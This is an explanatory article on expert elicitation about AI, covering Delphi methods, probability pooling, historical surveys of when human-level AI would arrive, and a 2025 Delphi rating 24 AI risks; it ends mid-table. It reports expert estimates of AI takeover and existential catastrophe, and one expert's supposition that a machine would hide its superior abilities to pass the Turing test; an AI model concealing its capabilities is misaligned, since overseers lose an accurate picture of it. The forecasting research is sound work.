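# Structured expert elicitation on AI capabilities, governance and catastrophic risk

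## What structured elicitation is and why it is applied to AI

Structured expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgments with questions and a method of combining the answers that the organisers fix in advance. It is mostly used in fields where people have to make decisions before the evidence is available. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency among the method's users. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), asking experts when an AI will be about as capable as people across most tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and what governments and companies should do about either.

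Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity or process, often in the form of probability distributions. Knol and colleagues also include questions without numerical answers, such as which causes belong in a model. This broader definition suits AI better because many elicitation exercises on AI produce ratings, checklists or scenarios.

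Much of the skill in structured elicitation is in finding questions that people can answer. Knol and colleagues describe a Dutch study of how Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, spreads while factories process chickens. The study's model needed coefficients that no expert could sensibly guess, so the organisers asked about quantities the experts knew from their work and calculated the coefficients from the answers.

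### Why put these questions to experts

People usually estimate a risk by counting past cases. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that an actuary can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the AI catastrophes that researchers model have not happened, and the near misses are poorly documented. There are also no past cases of AGI to count, and people disagree about what would qualify as AGI. Rules for governing it have no track record. Governance questions also depend partly on what people want, which counting cases would not settle.

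Tests of AI systems fill only part of this gap. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, can establish that a model solves certain hacking exercises, but not how much more money criminals will steal as a result, since that depends on the criminals, their targets and the people defending them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and should not replace it. Researchers therefore ask experts to estimate the link between capability and harm. Jackson and colleagues see this as partly compensating for weak evaluations, and they worry that heavy use of it shifts the whole burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

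A harder objection is that nobody may be an expert on these questions. Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where the best-known elicitation method began, sorted the information used in decisions by how much evidence supports it. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) called the well-confirmed part knowledge, the part with little or no support speculation, and the broad band between them "opinion". He thought his methods were suited to opinion, and doubted that decision-makers gain much from "refined speculation". Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* likewise separates topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Even where the knowledge exists, it may be split among different people. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought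 that useful estimates need people who know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare.

*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) defends elicitation on the grounds that, without a proper theory, one can either wait for one or use the intuitions of informed people as systematically as possible. Knol and colleagues similarly treat elicitation as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, on which policy can rest until someone does the research. Morgan adds that it is not a cheap alternative to that research. This defence works well for a question such as how often a criminal gang succeeds in building working malware, because some people have watched gangs try. It works much less well for the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century. Exercises on AI have asked both kinds of question.

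### One-shot surveys and the Delphi method

The simplest way to ask experts is a one-shot survey, which each person answers once without seeing the others' answers. Like structured elicitation, a careful survey has set questions and a rule for combining the answers, so the two are not sharply distinct. But survey respondents have no way to share what they know with each other.

Dalkey listed three problems with pooling experts' judgments in a face-to-face meeting. The person who talks most sways the group, though how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves personal interests instead of addressing the problem, and people bend towards the majority. RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange views without meeting. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see a summary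 of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

The summary usually contains two figures. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order from lowest to highest. The interquartile range is the stretch that holds the middle half of them, so that a quarter of the panel lies below it and a quarter above. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, walks through the rounds with the question of how many people would be alive in the year 2000:

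1. Each panellist writes down an estimate alone, and rates his or her own competence on the question from 1 (highest) to 4. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range.
2. The panellists see both figures and reconsider. They also give their reasons. Some with low estimates pointed to better birth control and rising prosperity; some with high ones pointed to medical advances and better farming.
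3. The panellists see the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on each side, and say which arguments fail to convince them and why.
4. The organisers send round the counter-arguments, and everyone gives a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

Each feature addresses one of Dalkey's complaints. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, and controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. The group answer is a statistic, so nobody has to give in to produce it, and opinions can still differ widely at the end.

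Organisers vary the procedure considerably. Helmer asked for reasons only from panellists whose answers lay outside the interquartile range. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers gave panellists histograms of their ratings, along with the raw comments and summaries of them. A histogram is more informative than a median because it can show that opinion is split into two groups.

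Another variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), restores discussion among the experts. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate, the group discusses the differences, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) follows this protocol and uses the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement.

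### Percentile forecasts

Brown's panellists each gave one number, which doesn't show how confident they were. An expert can give a percentile forecast instead. For example, an expert whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of AGI are 2032, 2045 and 2090 sees a 10 per cent chance that it arrives by 2032, an even chance by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2090. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar method, in which each expert gives a best guess and a range, and chooses the confidence level for that range.

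The distance between one expert's 10th and 90th percentiles measures that expert's own doubt, while the interquartile range of a panel measures how far the experts differ from each other. People easily confuse the two, but experts can agree closely and still be unsure. If ten experts all name 2045 as their 50th percentile, the interquartile range is zero, even if each of them thinks that 2032 and 2090 are quite possible.

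### Turning many answers into one

An aggregation rule combines the experts' individual estimates into one group figure. On questions about catastrophe, the choice of rule can affect that figure more than any revision an expert makes between rounds.

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 17.6 per cent.

A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). One per cent becomes 1/99, 2 per cent becomes 1/49, and the others become 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. The rule then multiplies the odds together and takes the fifth root, because there are five experts:

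1/99 × 1/49 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 3/2 = 3/737,352 ≈ 0.00000407

The fifth root of that is about 0.0835, or odds of roughly 1 to 12. Converting the odds back into a probability gives 0.0835 / 1.0835, about 7.7 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this rule logarithmic pooling, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. The ordinary mean is called linear pooling.

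So the panel's view is 5, 7.7 or 17.6 per cent, and no expert has changed a thing. The rules also react differently when one person does change:

| The five answers (per cent) | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 60 | 5 | 7.7 | 17.6 |
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 90 | 5 | 10.7 | 23.6 |
| 0.01, 2, 5, 20, 60 | 5 | 3.2 | 17.4 |

The median stays the same when the most worried expert becomes more worried, or when the least worried one goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The mean jumps in the first case but barely changes in the second, even though that expert's estimate has fallen a hundredfold. The geometric mean of odds falls by more than half in the second case. However, a single answer of exactly zero makes it zero, whatever the other experts answer.

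The right pooling rule depends on why the experts differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the rules for pairs of reports. If the reports come from rival pictures of the world, only one of which is correct, the mean, weighted by how likely each picture is, gives the true probability. If both sources are repeating the same evidence, the geometric mean of the odds does. If each source has independent evidence and started from even odds, the correct step is to multiply the odds. Applied to the five experts, that last rule would put the probability of the disaster at about 1 in 246,000, but hardly anyone would accept that their evidence is independent, because people who study AI risk read much the same papers.

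Members of AI panels seem to share most of their evidence and still disagree about basic premises, which may be why people still argue over which rule to use for combining their probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post, considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another, and cannot tell which to trust. The plain average, 5.5 per cent, looks reasonable in that case, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 per cent.

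The purpose of the estimate also matters. A planner who wants the expected damage has to account for rare, enormous losses, which raise the mean but leave the median unchanged. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) raises this problem for the damage done by each cyberattack. Experience from other fields offers limited help. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available methods, reported new controlled experiments, and found little empirical support for almost any of the choices an organiser has to make.

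### Agreement, stable disagreement and conformity

Khodyakov (2023) describes the aim of a Delphi as exploring whether a consensus exists, so a Delphi can end without one. Organisers set a consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must agree before an item counts as agreed. For some of its ratings on a five-point scale, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* requires at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. A panel of twenty would meet this threshold if thirteen people chose 4, six chose 3 or 5, and one chose 1. If one of the thirteen chose 5 instead, the panel would not meet it, because exactly 60 per cent of answers would be on the median.

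Other studies use different thresholds for consensus, so a claim that experts reached consensus is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists two weaknesses of such methods: definitions of consensus are inconsistent, and experts' conditional agreement is recorded as unconditional.

Some panels settle into stable disagreement. Helmer reported that opinions occasionally gathered around two separate values, perhaps because the two camps used different data or read the same data differently. He still considered this useful, since the rounds had brought out the reasoning on each side. The group median, however, represents neither camp in such a case. If five experts say 1 per cent and five say 40 per cent, the median is 20.5 per cent, which nobody on the panel believes. A policy Delphi instead sets out to find the main opposing positions. *Governing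 rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, used the first of its two rounds to find the issues on which the experts disagreed most.

Panellists may also converge because they conform. Helmer noticed that when outliers had to justify their answers, those without strong convictions drifted towards the median. He saw this as a way to separate firm opinions from loose ones, but it also means that answers can converge without anyone learning anything. In a small RAND test that Brown describes, answers converged even in a control group that received no feedback, and the group with feedback agreed more closely without being more accurate. The best clue is the reasons panellists give. Someone who names the argument that changed their answer has probably learned something, but someone who gives no reason may just be tired of being an outlier.

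### The kinds of exercise run on AI

RAND had a panel forecasting the future of automation as early as 1964, and the range of exercises has grown a great deal since. They differ most in what they produce:

| Kind of exercise | What the experts do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Date forecasts | Say when AI will reach a stated level of ability | Years, often as percentiles |
| Risk ratings | Score a list of harms, for instance by likelihood and severity | Ratings and probabilities |
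| Inputs for risk models | Estimate single steps in a chain that leads to harm | Probabilities and quantities for each step |
| Team forecasts | Research a question in a small team, argue it out and update | Probabilities of catastrophe |
| Governance ratings | Judge proposals by how desirable and how feasible they are | Ratings and a map of opposing positions |
| Consensus guidelines | Vote on what a published study must state | Checklists |
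| Scenario exercises | Judge which developments could shape the future, and how | Scenarios |
| Workshops | Work through a problem together in discussion | Lists of risks, scenarios and recommendations |

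## Forecasting dates for human-level AI, 1964 to 2012

Date forecasts are the oldest kind of exercise on AI. RAND ran one as a full Delphi in 1964, with four rounds and feedback between them. By the 2000s, organisers mostly handed out a questionnaire at a conference and collected it once. Some questionnaires carefully defined human-level AI and asked for a range of probabilities. But with only one round, organisers had no way to find out that people had misread a question, and respondents had no chance to reconsider their answers.

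### The RAND study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, tried to forecast trends in science and society up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and 14 or 15 people per panel typically answered each one.

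In the first round, for example, members of the science panel listed breakthroughs they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second, each panellist spread probabilities for each item over a series of time intervals, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of having happened. In the last two rounds, they told the panel which items it agreed on, sent back some of the disputed ones, and asked panellists whose estimates were far from the majority's to give reasons, which they passed on to the others.

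The automation panel's dates ran from the 1970s well into the next century:

| Development | Median year | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| People extending their intelligence through a direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
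| International agreements that guarantee everyone an economic minimum, paid for by automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's forecasts in order of median date. An automatic language translator with correct grammar appears between the forecasts for aircraft tracking (1974) and management decisions (1979), so its median lies between those dates. Their sketch of the world in 1984 includes translating machines.

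The study's closest equivalent to a forecast of human-level AI was for a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The organisers introduced this wording after the panel had considered machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, which about a quarter of those who answered said would never happen. With the new wording, the median forecast was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round, the organisers added that comprehending meant only responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the interquartile range shrank from 40 years to 16.

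Much of the change probably came from the question, which became clearer and much easier to satisfy, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the panelists had persuaded one another to agree. Gordon and Helmer thought better wording had also helped to narrow the science panel's ranges, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the feedback.

Across the panels, the interquartile range for an event was on average about as long as the time until its median date, so an event expected in 26 years would normally have a range of about 26 years. The automation panel therefore agreed unusually closely on when the IQ machine would arrive.

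The organisers acknowledged faults in the study. Panel membership changed between rounds, many questions were ambiguous, and panellists answered questions outside their fields. Some people answered questionnaires meant for other panels. Gordon and Helmer also accepted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, because a lone dissenter may turn out to be right.

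### AI researchers in the early 1970s

RAND's panels mixed people from many fields, whereas Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, ran a Delphi among AI specialists. The organisers, from Lockheed's research laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in the field might produce. The experts then gave dates for a prototype and a commercial version of each product, and judged how possible and how desirable its uses were.

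Asking for two dates removes an ambiguity found throughout the RAND study, where a panellist could take the arrival of a technology to mean its first demonstration or its everyday use. Products are also easier to recognise than levels of intelligence, but forecasts for products, however many, do not give a date for human-level AI.

At about the same time, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the adult human level. One per cent said 10 years, 17 per cent said 20, 19 per cent said 50 and 25 per cent said more than 50. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".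 *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the little that Michie published about the poll.

### Questionnaires at conferences

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. The audience, which included many prominent AI researchers, used wireless handsets to vote on multiple-choice questions. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said more than fifty years and 50 said never. Fewer than one in five expected it within fifty years.

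Two years later the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future, surveyed its own Global Catastrophic Risk Conference. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They don't state how many people replied. The medians were:

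| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
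| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI is the only cause with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. For nuclear war, the extinction figure is a tenth of the billion-death figure, and for a natural pandemic it is a hundredth. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

The total is roughly consistent with the estimates for individual risks. If the causes are independent, and nuclear war counts as part of all wars, the separate medians combine to about 16 per cent. That leaves a few percentage points for dangers missing from the list, and respondents suggested several, including a totalitarian world government. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and that cognitive biases had probably affected the estimates.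 The estimates are also one-off guesses from people who had chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophe.

### The AGI-09 assessment

The most carefully designed conference questionnaire came from AGI-09, a 2009 meeting in Washington for researchers who work directly on general AI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted it from earlier expert elicitations, chiefly one by Morgan and others on how aerosols affect the climate. Seventeen of the 21 attendees who answered said they were actively engaged in AI research.

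Instead of one definition of human-level AI, participants dated four milestones. These were passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. For each they gave the years by which they saw a 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent chance, and a best estimate. The median answers for the first three were:

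| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade problems | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The 50 per cent column uses the best estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes in its summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, that one participant apparently meant something else by "best guess".

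The medians suggest that AI would advance in order from a schoolchild's abilities to a Nobel laureate's, but many participants did not expect that order. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article on the results, reports agreement only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. One expert expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, reasoning that a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass for human. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. People who disagree about the order of the milestones have different ideas of what intelligence is, and a single date for human-level AI would have hidden those differences.

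Participants also gave dates on the assumption that general AI research received $100 billion a year. AI Impacts reports that this moved their forecasts by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several expected that much money to slow the work down. Goertzel and colleagues took these doubts as sincere because the experts stood to gain from the money. RAND's weapons panel had answered a similar question in 1964, when it dated new weapon systems with and without a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the panel expected the programme to at least halve the waiting time.

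Participants also estimated the chance that the first AI to pass the Turing test would turn out badly for humanity, depending on whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. Four put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases. The others' estimates varied widely, and most thought it mattered who built the AI.

### The Winter Intelligence survey

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 questionnaires at a conference on machine intelligence that the Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. The response rate was about 41 per cent, and respondents included philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers. The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as one that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social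 skills. It asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such intelligence being developed.

The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The interquartile range for the 50 per cent date ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest date anyone gave for it was 3050. Two respondents implied that human-level AI would never happen, and three put the eventual chance somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. Many respondents gave substantial probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, so a panel average would have shown a middling expectation that few of them held.

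Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents for a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Of the 24 answers, eight involved emulating a brain or an animal, from a mouse to a monkey. Others named winning an Oxford Union-style debate, an AI that could do AI research at a human level, and a machine as capable as a toddler. One respondent thought the milestone had already passed.

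The survey also asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the best human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in a match to be played within weeks. The median respondent gave it a 64.5 per cent chance, and Watson won. A single question can't establish whether the group was good at forecasting. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of an already self-selected group.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

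Each of the earlier conference surveys had questioned people at a single event. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what a wider range of experts thought, and in 2012 and 2013 they sent the same questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI, the participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many were sceptical of large claims about AI.
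- AGI, the participants in two Oxford conferences on general AI in December 2012. Most did technical work, and the group was committed to pursuing general AI.
- EETN, the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- TOP100, the hundred most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

Müller had organised the first conference, and the two of them had organised or hosted the Oxford ones.

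Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it might associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as an intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The first question, about promising research approaches, was meant to make respondents think about the problem before they estimated dates. The second told them to assume that science continued "without major negative disruption" and asked: "By what year would you see a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability" that such a machine exists? Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or "never".

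The table shows median dates and the median probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching the high level. The last column shows the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe.

| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% | Far beyond humans within 30 years | Extremely bad |
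|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

A few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once in each group, so the number of respondents was slightly lower than 170. The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, four decades later than the median, because a few people chose dates centuries away.

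The averages leave out everyone who answered "never". Only 7 people gave that answer for the 50 per cent date, but 28 did for the 90 per cent date. Counting those 28 as the latest answers would move the median for that date to about the 60th percentile of the people who gave a year, which is probably somewhat later than 2075. In the first question, 17.8 per cent agreed that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, which fits badly with only 4 per cent answering "never" for the 50 per cent date.

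### What a second round would have caught

The conference questionnaires had several features of structured elicitation. What they lacked was any exchange between the experts:

| Exercise | Replies | Form of the answer | Conditions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1964 | 82 people | Years for a 50% and, for some panels, a 90% chance | Crash programme (weapons only) | 4 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 votes | A choice of periods | None | 1 |
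| Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, 2008 | Not stated | Probabilities by 2100 at three death tolls | None | 1 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people | Years for four probabilities and a best estimate, for four milestones | $100 billion a year in funding | 1 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | No global catastrophe | 1 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 replies | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | No major disruption to science | 1 |

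The usual argument for a second round is that experts learn from each other's reasons. These surveys suggest another, that the first round shows what is wrong with the questions. Because of a typing error, some copies of the AGI-09 questionnaire mentioned $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so participants weren't all answering the same question about funding. Some participants also asked which version of the Turing test the questionnaire referred to. In conversation, the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour-long test, since chatbots might cheat their way through a five-minute one. Participants who didn't ask presumably decided for themselves which version to assume.

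Müller and Bostrom realised afterwards that "most human professions" could mean most of the occupations that exist or the occupations that most people have. These are very different targets because a few common jobs employ many people. RAND's automation panel had an equally vague question in its second round, but the organisers were able to rewrite it twice.

A single round of elicitation also cannot show whether the dates differ because participants had different evidence or because they read the question differently. An AGI-09 participant who expected AI to pass the Turing test in 2020 and one who expected it decades later may have had different versions of the test in mind.

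### Did attendance select for believers?

The median forecast in these surveys may reflect who chose to attend, since people who go to a conference on artificial general intelligence presumably think it is worth discussing. AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 participants probably highly selected for optimism about timing. Müller and Bostrom's four groups allow a partial test of this effect, because two of them were not conference audiences.

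The effect on the date itself is moderate. The AGI group's median date for an even chance was 2040, and the most-cited authors' was 2050. The sceptical philosophers at PT-AI gave 2048, so early forecasts seem to depend on the subject of the conference rather than on attendance itself. The four groups' dates for a 10 per cent chance are within four years of each other.

The AGI group still has a large effect on the overall median. It made up 20 per cent of the people invited but 42 per cent of the replies, because its members were far more likely to respond than members of the other groups. The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, while the average of the four group medians is 2047.

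The groups differ much more about what happens after human-level AI arrives. The AGI group gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would far surpass humans within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave 50 per cent. Müller and Bostrom's summary states that experts expect superintelligence in less than 30 years, which describes the AGI group fairly well but the most-cited authors poorly. Their "one in three" chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome comes from the two conference audiences, whereas the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors put it at about one in five. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, was a promising route for 46 per cent of the AGI group and for none of the most-cited authors.

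So selection seems to bring the date forward by about a decade, and to change opinions about the consequences much more. But this comparison covers only people who replied, and 71 of the hundred most-cited authors and nine in ten of the Greek researchers did not. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a silly topic has little reason to answer a survey about it. The replies show that about 14 or 15 of the hundred most-cited authors saw an even chance by 2050, and very little about the rest.

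The vote at AI@50 suggests that the missing opinions could matter. There, 81 per cent of voters put the earliest possible date more than fifty years away (after 2056) or said never. Goertzel and colleagues described their AGI-09 results as broadly in line with that vote, which is hard to accept when most of their own participants expected a machine to pass the Turing test by about 2040. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a stricter test than doing most jobs. AI@50 voters also chose a date from a short list and did not give probabilities. But they only had to press a button from their seats, so sceptics needed very little motivation to answer. Selection probably explains a good part of the difference, though these data cannot show how much.

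### How the dates have fared

The automation panel's forecast was too early, despite unusually close agreement among its members. No computer could sit a general IQ test, let alone score 150, in 1990, the panel's median date, or in 2000, its upper quartile. Gordon and Helmer found that panellists' 90 per cent dates were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50 per cent dates. By that ratio, the panel would have been 90 per cent confident by about 2011, which was still too early. Language models of the 2020s probably meet the description, but the date is hard to fix because their training text may have included the tests.

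*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), RAND's own retrospective, counts automated translators among the forecasts that came true, but whether the panel got the date right depends on how one reads the question. The US Air Force was using machine translation by about 1970, so the panel was right if a working system was enough. However, the panel's item specified correct grammar, and ordinary users did not have reliably fluent translation until the 2010s. Separate prototype and commercial dates, of the kind Firschein and colleagues asked for, would have made the forecast easier to judge.

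The automation panel was much closer on simpler tasks. It expected automated searching of legal information in the 1970s, and the Lexis database opened to lawyers in 1973. On other subjects, the RAND panels erred in both directions. They expected a permanent moon base by 1984, and they expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, though it had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020.

The surveys of 2009 to 2013 are harder to score, because most of their dates are still in the future. Language models could do third-grade schoolwork by the early 2020s, ahead of the AGI-09 median of 2030, and chatbots have since passed short versions of the Turing test. Müller and Bostrom's survey put a 10 per cent chance on a machine that could do most human jobs by 2022, and no such machine had appeared by then. This doesn't count against the forecast, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should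 fail to happen nine times out of ten.

The predicted wait for human-level AI has changed little. RAND's panel put its IQ machine 26 years ahead in 1964, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents put theirs 27 or 28 years ahead. The 2023 survey that AI Impacts lists had a median of 2047, which was 24 years ahead. This is only a loose pattern, because the targets were different each time. Müller and Bostrom remarked before giving their own results that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever one asks.

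## Rating 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi

In the autumn of 2025, five researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi on AI risk. Unlike the conference surveys, it had three rounds, with feedback between them. The researchers asked experts how much harm AI would do by 2030 for each of 24 kinds of risk, rather than when human-level AI would arrive. Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The main finding was that for 18 of the 24 risks, experts on average saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years.

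### The panel and the scale

The list of risks came from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who sorted the risks in existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The categories include toxic content, fraud, environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals.

Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. To recruit them, the organisers emailed people from a database they had built, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a form where anyone could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. In total, 272 people from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them (79 per cent) completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November.

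Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the study in effect had 24 overlapping panels. The largest, on AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, had 163 members, and the smallest, on environmental harm, had 34.

For each risk, a panellist distributed 100 points over five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The organisers described each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

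| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
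| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Suppose a panellist puts 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. Their mean severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.35, and their estimated chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The organisers averaged both figures over everyone who rated the risk. Mean severity gives each step on the scale equal weight, so moving a point from severe to catastrophic raises it by the same amount as moving one from negligible to minor, even though the harm grows far more.

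Each panellist rated the risks under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. The organisers deliberately kept the second description vague, because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored panellists to a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know. They accept that panellists probably had different policies in mind. One panellist objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nobody runs nuclear safety that way.

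### The most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The panel column gives the number of people who claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Panel | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
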